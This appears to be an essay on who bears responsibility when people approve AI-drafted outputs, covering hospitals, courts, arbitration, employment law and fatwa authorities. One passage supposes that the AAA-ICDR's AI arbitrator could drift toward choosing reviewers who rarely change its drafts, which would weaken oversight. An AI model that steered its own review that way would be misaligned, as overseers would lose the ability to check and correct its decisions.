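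The nurse who writes her own reply comes closest to meeting all the conditions. She is accountable for it much as if she had consulted a textbook. The hospital still shares responsibility if the tool is poor, since the workers in Gao and Jiang's experiment gave worse answers with bad suggestions than with no suggestions.

Responsibility for an approved AI draft depends on the reviewer's working conditions. A nurse with two minutes and the patient's record on her screen should notice that a draft ignores his stroke. If she has 15 seconds and the record is four screens away, the hospital should be responsible for most of what she misses.

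The interpreting doctor has the competence and authority to decide, but she may not know all the relevant facts. She should answer for overlooking a stroke that is in the record but missing from the summary, provided she had time to open the record. She can hardly be held accountable for missing a symptom that the model's questions didn't cover if nothing in the transcript hints at it. Several physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's cases also complained that they couldn't contact the patient, so they had less power than their role suggested.

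### The responsibility gap

When a system replies by itself, nobody meets the conditions for being responsible for that reply. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines therefore cause some harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

He starts with ordinary products. The manufacturer specifies how a product will behave, which lets the user predict the result and take over responsibility for it. If someone burns down their house with a normal candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

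Nobody can write such a specification for a machine that changes its own behaviour. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its settings since leaving the factory. Mistakes aren't a defect in such a lift, because it learns by trial and error. Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to give up these machines, so he concludes that society has to deal with the gap. A language model in a hospital usually doesn't keep learning from one patient to the next, but its individual replies are still hard to predict.

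An expert could check every output and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this solution in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He writes that the program is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert. This is reasonable for remote clinics, but a hospital may have plenty of nurses and use drafts to save their time. Draft and release can then fill the responsibility gap, provided the nurse meets Matthias's own conditions for responsibility, which are that she knows the relevant facts, decides freely and has suitable alternatives.

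The argument is weaker when it concludes from unpredictable outputs that nobody is responsible. A hospital can't predict which replies will be wrong, but if tests show that 2% are, it can expect about 20 faulty replies in every thousand. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. But a hospital that knows the error rate and still lets the system write to patients has made a decision it can be asked to defend, even though there may be nobody to blame for a particular faulty reply.

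### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to specify when people remain responsible for what a machine does. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments accepted the principle without agreeing on a definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop is not enough if her only task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

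Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and would still do so if the circumstances changed. The paper's example of a failure is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It got the test pictures right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A model that drafts replies to patients and tells all of them to keep taking their tablets could look equally reliable until a patient wrote that he kept fainting.

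Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. There is still a responsibility gap, even though every role is filled, because no single person understands both. The same could happen in a hospital if the developer knows that the model often leaves out past strokes, while the nurse knows that she will get the blame but hasn't been told about the omissions.

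Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible for having drunk before driving. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot has to check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let him do his duty, or have someone else check. Designers must make this possible.

By this reasoning, a nurse who agrees to approve forty drafts in ten minutes can't excuse herself by saying she had no time. This is fair only if she could have refused. If refusing would have cost her her job, most of the responsibility goes back to the manager who set the quota. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a similar judgement about a well-known philosophical case. A captain makes a man called Jim choose a prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. The judgement is that the captain is responsible,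 because he created the choice.

Their theory doesn't require anyone to approve each output. People can exercise control earlier, when they design the system and its surroundings. For example, a city could give self-driving cars separate lanes so that they never meet cyclists. A hospital could keep its system from handling any question about stopping a drug. A well-tested set of fixed answers to simple questions may then be under better control than drafts that a nurse approves in a hurry.

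The theory is less helpful about how much control is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the required reliability depends on the context, so a hospital still has to decide how many wrong replies it will accept. They also point out that a system under meaningful control can serve bad goals, because the people in control may have them.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studied whom people blame after an accident. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation.

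One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the relevant tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged part that started the trouble. Early headlines blamed human error. The presidential commission described such systemic problems, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

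Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose until the plane stalled. The angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the warning came back.

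Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A failed handover therefore counts as the pilot's failure, even if the design made it likely. A software company can get similar protection by labelling its drafts "for clinician review". Any error that reaches a patient then looks like the reviewing clinician's failure.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that it had delivered no dose. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technician couldn't have known about the fault, and that investigators had traced it to the software before the story became public. A nurse who approves drafts is in a worse position than that technician, because the hospital's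 log shows that the error was on her screen.

Elish writes about perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, not about legal liability. She accepts that automation has made flying much safer and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way.

A person in a moral crumple zone may also have done something wrong. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognize her. Uber's software had also disabled the car's original automatic braking. But the safety driver was looking down, and police said she had probably been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got probation. It was fair to hold her responsible for not watching the road, but Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly.

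### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Green argues that governments build such crumple zones into their rules. He examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but they suggested that the person must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider other information.

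His first objection is that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The low rates at which people catch errors in AI-drafted replies support this. His second objection is that the promise of oversight makes unreliable systems acceptable. An agency can adopt an algorithm that nobody would trust to decide alone, then blame the official who was supposed to correct it.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's risk score from a program called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, arguing that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and that if the score does change sentences, the court can't defend its use by saying they would have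 been the same without it.

After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the three companies behind the technology blamed the way the police had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have been more careful, but Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

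He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it needs an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. A hospital could similarly measure its nurses' catch rate before relying on them, and publish the result.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Reviewers can't look up the answer to such a question the way a nurse can look up a dose. He also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. So his first objection doesn't hold for every task. An institution should still have to show that its reviewers catch errors before it cites their review as a reason to trust the system.

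### The case for a named approver

Even an approver with little time may be better than none. Responsibility for software is often spread over so many programmers, managers and suppliers that nobody has to answer for a failure. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. If a nurse's name is on an AI-drafted reply, the patient knows whom to ask. She can reopen his case, correct the advice and apologize. She may also notice and report that the model has missed a stroke for the third time this month.

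Naming the person who approves an output can also make her more careful, since she has a professional licence to lose. The flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues supports this. A company that can treat compensation as a running cost has less reason to worry about a single reply.

On the other hand, her name may make the hospital less careful. If patients and courts blame her, the managers have less reason to buy a better model or give her more time. And if she can't really check the drafts, patients who see her name will wrongly believe that someone considered their case.

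The hospital can keep her name on the replies despite both problems. It can accept liability for every reply, whoever approved it, and discipline a nurse only for faults that she had the time and information to notice. It would need to record her workload as well as her approvals, so that a log of forty approvals in ten minutes would count mainly against the hospital. With these rules, a named approver is clearly better than none, because the patient has a person who can answer him and keeps his claim against the institution.

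### The credit score that counted as a decision

European law has had to address what counts as real human involvement in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Its exceptions cover contracts, consent and specific laws. On a literal reading, an organization could avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve".

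According to regulators' guidance that Green quotes, a decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if someone has only "rubberstamped" it. Human involvement has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant information.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains that the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), first interpreted the article in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells these scores to banks. A woman who was refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. One could argue that SCHUFA had only prepared the decision, since the bank made the final one.

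In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports that the judges noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR* adds that the court wanted to prevent companies from getting around Article 22. Without this ruling, the credit agency could say that it had decided nothing, while the bank might be unable to explain the score.

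The court looked at how much the score influenced the result, and the same test could apply within a single organization. If a hospital's software ranks patients for treatment and doctors follow the ranking almost every time, the ranking may count as the decision. An ordinary reply about tablets is less likely to count as one, because the patient can ignore it.

A high approval rate, like the one in the LearnLM trial, can mean that the system is usually right rather than that the reviewer is careless. Green criticizes guidance that treats frequent agreement as a warning sign, because reviewers may respond by overruling correct decisions. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would be a better test of how carefully they review.

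### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for problems, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

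Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the organization that uses the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, although a court could reasonably count time as part of "support". If time didn't count, a hospital that trains its nurses well but gives them 15 seconds per draft might claim to have complied.

The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. In a case like the one in Detroit, two officers would have had to compare the faces. The rule would help only if neither relied on the other to catch a mistake.

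These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

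### Therapy in Illinois and dismissals in California

Illinois regulates therapists' use of AI much more strictly. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own or communicating directly with clients as a therapist would. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. Therapists can also use AI for administrative work and notes, but they must get the client's consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. They remain fully responsible for what the system produces, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

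The Act allows draft and release for treatment plans but bans fully automated therapy. It would probably also ban a service like Therabot, even if staff monitored every conversation, because the program communicates directly with clients. The Act doesn't specify what a proper review involves. A therapist who approves a plan without reading it is fully responsible for it, but her approval may not make her client any safer.

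California's proposed rules on dismissals are much more specific about what the person has to do. The No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which the state legislature passed in 2026, would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). The bill was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's signature in early September. If he signs it, the rules take effect on 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, and HR Dive reports that he objected to its "unfocused" notice requirements, which applied even to harmless tools.

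Under SB 947, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system would need a person to review and corroborate its output. According to a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version, the reviewer would have to investigate independently and collect supporting evidence, such as personnel files, samples of the worker's output or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer couldn't corroborate the system's output, or found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer could not use it against the worker. The final text may differ in detail.

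Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because she scanned too few parcels. Under a simple approval rule, her manager could look at the number and click "agree". The California rule would require him to look beyond the software, and he might find that her scanner had been broken for a week. He could then defend his own judgement without the software's help, which is close to the independence that Baum and Laux require.

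Employers might avoid the investigation by claiming that the software was only one factor among many. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), workers could find out whether AI was used against them and ask for the data behind the decision. These rights would give workers some protection by helping them show how much the software had mattered.

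### Air Canada's chatbot and the lawyers' invented cases

Someone can be liable for an AI system's words even if nobody approved them. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, and a page the chatbot linked to gave the correct rule. Air Canada refused the refund.

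In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and held the company responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the site against another.

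The case is a good practical answer to Matthias, although the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts and the sum was small. No employee had chosen the words or could have predicted them, and the airline still had to pay. The law can close a gap in liability without finding an individual to blame. A hospital can be liable for its system's mistakes without a nurse's approval, so if it requires that approval, the approval should help the patient in some other way.

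Courts hold professionals responsible for the AI-generated text they sign. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it produced court decisions that didn't exist. A colleague signed the filing that cited them without reading any of the cases. A federal judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fake decisions after doubts arose. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but American lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents.

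Such cases have since become common. By the end of 2025, a database kept by legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions worldwide about AI-invented material. Many involved people without a lawyer, so the total is not a count of sanctioned lawyers. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were invented. The court said that the lawyer responsible for a filing must personally read and verify every citation in it.

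Courts don't always hold the institution responsible along with the person who approved the output. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from a case over invented citations, although only one of them had used ChatGPT. She didn't sanction their firm, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such mistakes. That seems fair because the firm had warned its lawyers about AI, but it would be much less fair to excuse an employer that had made checking impossible.

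These lawyers are easier to blame than the nurse. They could have looked up each case in a few minutes, they had the training to read it, and nobody could force them to sign. Checking every citation will also expose an invented one, whereas a nurse can check every sentence of a draft and still miss the stroke that it doesn't mention.

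## Who is the author of an AI-assisted judgement

American judges often sign opinions that their law clerks drafted, and lawyers still treat these decisions as the judge's own. The judge is the author of the judgement, though not of the text, provided she decided the case herself and checked what the clerk wrote. A nurse who thinks through a model's draft and sends it unchanged is in much the same position as the judge.

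But a model can supply the result and the reasons for it as well as the words, and the person who signs may add only her name. Whether the judgement is then hers depends on what makes a judgement someone's own.

### Independence, defence and signature

Suppose a builder claims $40,000 for extra work, a model drafts a decision that awards him $28,000, and the draft goes to three arbitrators. Ames reads the contract and the invoices and arrives at $28,000 before opening the draft. Brook starts with the draft but checks it against the documents, and she could explain to the builder why he didn't get the other $12,000. Cole glances at the draft and signs it.

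Ames is the only author if authorship requires reaching the judgement independently. Brook is also an author if being able to defend the judgement is enough, and all three are authors if signing it is enough.

Independence is the best evidence that the arbitrator, not the model, settled the matter, but it is too strict as a requirement. Judges hear lawyers argue before they decide, and nobody thinks that a judge who found one side convincing has failed to judge. Brook would meet Baum and Laux's milder version, which requires only that the person could have reached the judgement by other means. So would Cole if he is competent, even though he didn't use his competence.

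If being able to defend a judgement makes someone its author, she can still be the author after a draft has persuaded her. But a good lawyer can defend almost any result, including one she would never have reached. An arbitration body could test for this by taking an old case and giving half of a group of arbitrators a draft awarding $28,000, and the other half an equally well-written draft awarding $10,000. If most arbitrators in both groups signed their drafts and gave sensible explanations, the drafts would have determined the amount. Defending a judgement should therefore include explaining why the main alternative is worse.

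Courts have practical reasons to rely on the signature, since everyone then knows which text is binding and who has to answer for it. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticized trial judges who copy the winning lawyer's proposed findings word for word, but held that the findings are still the court's. Cole, however, passes the signature test without having judged anything. A signature therefore makes a decision official without showing that the signatory made it.

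### The AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have a private arbitrator decide it instead of a court. The decision, called an award, is binding, and courts can set it aside only on a few grounds, such as a serious failure to follow the procedure. On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division, together known as the AAA-ICDR, launched what the organization calls an AI arbitrator (AAA-ICDR, 2025). It covers two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone.

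Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) describes the procedure and reports that the model was trained on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards. Both parties have to opt in, and if the respondent declines, the case follows the ordinary process. The parties exchange written submissions in cycles of ten business days, without a hearing. The system summarizes the claims, evidence and legal authorities, lets the parties correct the summaries, and then produces a preliminary decision. It also picks a human arbitrator from the association's national list. The arbitrator reviews the decision, revises it if necessary and issues it as the award.

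The parties' corrections are a strength of this design, because the parties know the facts better than anyone else and each has a strong reason to notice an omission. If the system overlooks an email in which the owner approved the extra work, the builder will complain. But the parties check only the summaries, so only the arbitrator checks the reasoning before the award is final.

Whether she becomes the author of the judgement depends on how she does this. The procedure requires her to review a decision, but Mondaq's account doesn't mention any duty to form a view before she sees it. She could therefore work like Brook or like Cole, and the parties couldn't tell which from the award. The American Arbitration Association (2025) says the AI arbitrator doesn't decide cases on its own. This is true in the sense that a person issues every award. To show that arbitrators also decide the cases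 themselves, the association could publish how often they change the result and how often they catch errors it has planted in drafts.

The system also chooses its own reviewer, which is a small worry. If it began selecting arbitrators who rarely change anything more often than others, the review would weaken without anyone deciding that it should. There is no evidence of this, but picking the arbitrator at random from those with the right expertise would rule it out.

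The parties have agreed to this procedure, so nobody is deceiving them. The association claims it saves at least 35% of the cost and 20–25% of the time, and a builder in a $40,000 dispute may reasonably care more about those savings than about who weighed the invoices first. His consent makes the procedure fair, but it doesn't make an arbitrator who only glanced at the draft the author of the judgement.

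Very little is public about how much people use the service. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026) reported in March that the service had processed its first official case, but this is weak evidence because the site wrote the article with AI assistance and gave no details. No court challenge to its awards seems to have become public. The association nonetheless plans to extend the service to other industries and larger claims, and the vice president in charge told the law firm Akin that it is "a platform, not a one-off tool" (Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026)).

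### Two awards that the losing side challenged

Parties have challenged arbitration awards, alleging that the arbitrator used AI without telling them. John LaPaglia, a user of the Steam gaming platform, lost an arbitration against its owner, Valve. In April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, claiming that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI (LaPaglia, 2025, *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*).

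His evidence was circumstantial. According to International Arbitration, the arbitrator had told the parties that he once used ChatGPT to write an article for his aviation club and that he was about to travel to the Galápagos. The arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefing, over the holidays, as Reynolds notes in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*. The award also contained claims that nobody had made in the case, for example that the children's game platform Roblox was doing well with "horror elements". The petition, excerpted in Reason (2025), called such mistakes telltale signs of AI and also relied on ChatGPT's assessment that the award was probably AI-generated.

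ChatGPT's output on whether the decision was machine-written is weak evidence, because language models are unreliable at recognizing machine-written text. Writing 29 pages in 15 days isn't suspicious, since that is about two pages a day. The Roblox passage is better evidence, but it mainly shows that the arbitrator didn't check his text. Even proof that ChatGPT wrote every sentence wouldn't show who decided the case, because the arbitrator might have decided for Valve on the evidence and then had a model write up the decision.

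The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 without considering any of this, because the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than $75,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. It is therefore still unclear under American law how much AI use makes an award invalid. The arbitration association's own standards don't settle the question either. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* points out that they don't explain how a party could prove misuse or what the remedy would be.

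A Canadian court did reach the question a few months later, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. A clinic had claimed 1,225,000 Canadian dollars from a health authority, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. Every legal source he cited was invented, including three court decisions and an article attributed to a real professor. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award, in what Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the first publicly reported case of its kind. The judge concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated his decision to AI, and needed no expert evidence for this because the fictitious sources were the award's only legal authorities.

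The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, gave *Global Arbitration Review* a different account. He said he had assessed the facts and the contract himself, drafted the award, and only then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check. If that is right, he reached his judgement independently but couldn't defend the reasons he published for it.

The annulment seems right even on his account, because the losing party is entitled to reasons it can examine, and the legal part of these reasons relied on cases that did not exist. A harder objection is that judges and arbitrators often look for supporting cases after they have formed a view. That is acceptable as long as they read the cases, because they may find one that contradicts their view and change their minds. Invented cases don't provide this check, because they are made up to fit the view of the person who asked for them.

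Other countries might treat the same award differently. In England, Mayer Brown explains, the challenger would have to show that the tribunal might well have reached another result without the irregularity, so Jeanniot's award might survive if his account were true. In France, only a natural person can be an arbitrator, and a court could annul an award if a party proved that AI had actually decided the case. The French rule protects the parties' right to a human decision, even if the result would have been the same.

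The Quebec court also ruled that an arbitrator must write the award himself and may not delegate this to another person or an AI tool, although he can use AI for help, as he would a law clerk. Read literally, the ruling would forbid the AAA-ICDR's procedure, in which AI writes the first draft. But Mayer Brown recommends that procedure as an example of good safeguards, presumably because the parties agree to it and a person must review the result. A court will probably have to decide whether the parties' consent is enough to allow it.

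### Court orders that judges withdrew

Parties to a lawsuit usually can't choose their judge or consent to her methods. In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew decisions after lawyers pointed out serious errors. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the errors included misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case and quotations of things the defendants never said.

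Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission (Neals, 2025). In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order (Wingate, 2025). Both judges wrote that staff had published an early draft by mistake, before the usual review. If so, each order was official for a time although nobody had finished judging its contents. Under the signature test, these drafts were the judges' own decisions as soon as they appeared on the court's docket, so that test establishes little about who weighed a case.

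Wingate also maintained that the errors didn't affect the core legal reasoning or the outcome, but the appeals court wasn't convinced. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit lifted the injunction he had later granted and sent the case to another judge, because an objective observer might doubt that the proceedings were impartial. When an order contains invented people, the parties have little reason to believe the judge when he says he thought about the rest.

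Neals has since made his ban on generative AI a written policy. In Wingate's chambers, a second clerk must now review every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of every case it cites. Printing the cases will expose invented ones and make it easier for the judge to read the real ones, but it won't reveal that a draft has overlooked one side's best argument.

Federal judges received interim guidance on 31 July 2025, days after both incidents. According to a summary by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), it cautions them against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases. It recommends that they verify everything AI produces, take extreme care with new legal questions, and consider whether to disclose that they used it, and it reminds them that they are accountable for the result. New York's state courts adopted their own interim rules that October,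 according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025). Their chief administrative judge stressed that AI isn't designed to replace human judgement, but the rules say it can be useful for drafting.

Federal judges' policies on AI vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna et al., 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 responded. About one in three allowed AI in their chambers, and one in four had no official policy. With so few responses, the true share that allows it could easily be ten points higher or lower, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. A judge told Law360 that each of the 94 federal districts sets its own policy (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026).

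Writing is often part of deciding, so the two can't be cleanly divided between a model and a judge. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they chose a result and then found they couldn't justify it. A model will write a fluent justification for either side, so a judge who picks the winner and has a model supply the reasons loses one of the best checks on her own judgement. A law clerk can tell her, without being asked, that the argument doesn't work. A model may tell her this too, but she first has to ask it for the best case against her result.

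### Fatwas and the mufti's responsibility

A fatwa is an answer by a qualified scholar, called a mufti, to a question about Islamic law. Dubai's Virtual Ifta, launched in 2019, was an early attempt to automate fatwas. It could answer about 205 questions about prayer, according to The Financial Express' *Dubai launches world’s first fatwa service using artificial intelligence*. When it couldn't determine what a user meant, it offered a few options. Before the first answer, users saw a notice that the replies were generated automatically and could contain errors.

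Pimentel writes in *Chat GPMufti* that the government discontinued the service within two years and turned to more business-oriented uses of AI. Demand for answers remains high. Dubai's Fatwa Department issued 134,807 fatwas in the first half of 2025, or about 745 a day, according to IACAD, the city's Islamic affairs department.

Jordan's Iftaa Department, which issues fatwas for the state, published a much stricter position in April 2026. In *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, al-Sharif (2026) allows a mufti to use AI to collect scholars' opinions, index evidence, organize earlier fatwas and help define exactly what scholars disagree about. But he writes that a fatwa "cannot be attributed" to AI and that the mufti bears the whole religious responsibility. The article is by a researcher and isn't a formal fatwa.

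Al-Sharif in effect applies all three tests. AI must serve the mufti's independent legal reasoning, not generate it. The mufti must understand a ruling's context and effects before passing it on, and he would need that understanding to defend it. He also answers for the ruling as his own. For major new questions, al-Sharif advises against using AI except to understand the facts. This makes sense because on such questions a model has the fewest reliable sources and the mufti has the least to check its output against.

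The permitted uses can still influence the judgement. A model might collect eight opinions on an inheritance question and miss a ninth, or describe a disagreement about local custom as one about the wording of a will. The mufti may then reason carefully and reach a conclusion he would have rejected with better material. He is still the judgement's author, as the doctor is when a summary omits a stroke, but he has answered a slightly different question from the one he was asked.

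Egypt's religious authorities take a similar view. *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, from Dar Al-Ifta, rules that Muslims may not rely on AI applications for a fatwa. It quotes an old description of the mufti as "signatory to the words of Allah Almighty". This signature is serious because the mufti vouches that a law he didn't make applies to the person in front of him. In January 2026 the same institution ruled against relying "independently or entirely" on AI to interpret the Quran, according to Aaj News' *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026). The Grand Mufti objected to relying solely on AI, as Ata reports in *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?*, so the ruling leaves room for a scholar who uses it to find passages and commentaries.

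These authorities give two different kinds of reason. The Egyptian fatwa argues mostly that current applications make mistakes, contradict settled rulings and can't take changing circumstances into account. That argument weakens as models improve. *Artificial Intelligence An Assistant or a Mufti*, from Jordan's General Iftaa' Department, argues that a mufti must be *mukallaf* (accountable for his acts under religious law) and that AI is neither accountable nor alive, an objection that greater accuracy would not answer.

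The accountability argument matters less for simple questions. Someone who wants to know how many times to bow in the morning prayer could look it up in a book, and Virtual Ifta was essentially a more searchable version of such a book. Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, distinguishes between finding information and seeking authoritative guidance (‘Ayyad, *Resolving Family Issues*). He accepts that AI can help people find sources, compare opinions and prepare their questions for a scholar. He worries most about questions such as whether a divorce is valid, because the person may have left out years of conflict behind the question, and a wrong answer could break up a family.

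Some clerics in Iran are more enthusiastic. Ayatollah Alireza Arafi has urged the country's seminaries to get involved with modern technology, according to Firstpost, and the large seminary in Qom has partnered with a local AI research centre. Mohammad Ghotbi, who heads a state-linked technology organization in Qom, said that AI can't replace senior clerics but could help them issue a fatwa "in five hours instead of 50 days" (Asharq Al-Awsat's *FT*).

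Ghotbi, who promotes technology for a living, was describing a hope, not a measured result. His numbers also show where the Iranian and Jordanian positions could conflict. Both treat AI as an assistant and the scholar as the author. But a cleric who studies texts for weeks also forms his judgement as he reads. If software does the reading and he spends five hours on its summary, he can still check the sources and defend the ruling, but he is less likely to come across the passage that would have changed his mind.

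### Rules that treat reviewed text differently

Lawmakers have also had to decide when a person's work on AI-generated text changes its legal status. Three rules give very different answers.

| Rule | What a person has to do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act | Review the text or exercise editorial control; a person or organization must also hold editorial responsibility for publishing it | The publisher doesn't have to disclose that AI generated a text that informs the public on matters of public interest |
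| California's AB 3030 | A licensed or certified health care provider reads and reviews the message | The clinic can leave out the AI notice and the instructions for reaching a person |
| US copyright law, as the Copyright Office explained it in January 2025 | Contribute original expression, for example by rewriting the text or by selecting and arranging parts of it creatively | She gets copyright in her own contribution, but not in the rest |

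Article 50(4), which was due to apply from August 2026, comes closest to the signature test. A newspaper needs human review, but the Act doesn't specify how thorough it has to be, and the editor doesn't have to change a word. The rule relies mostly on the newspaper's responsibility for what it publishes. If the article turns out to be false, readers know whom to blame, so a paper with a reputation to protect has much more reason to check than a website nobody has heard of.

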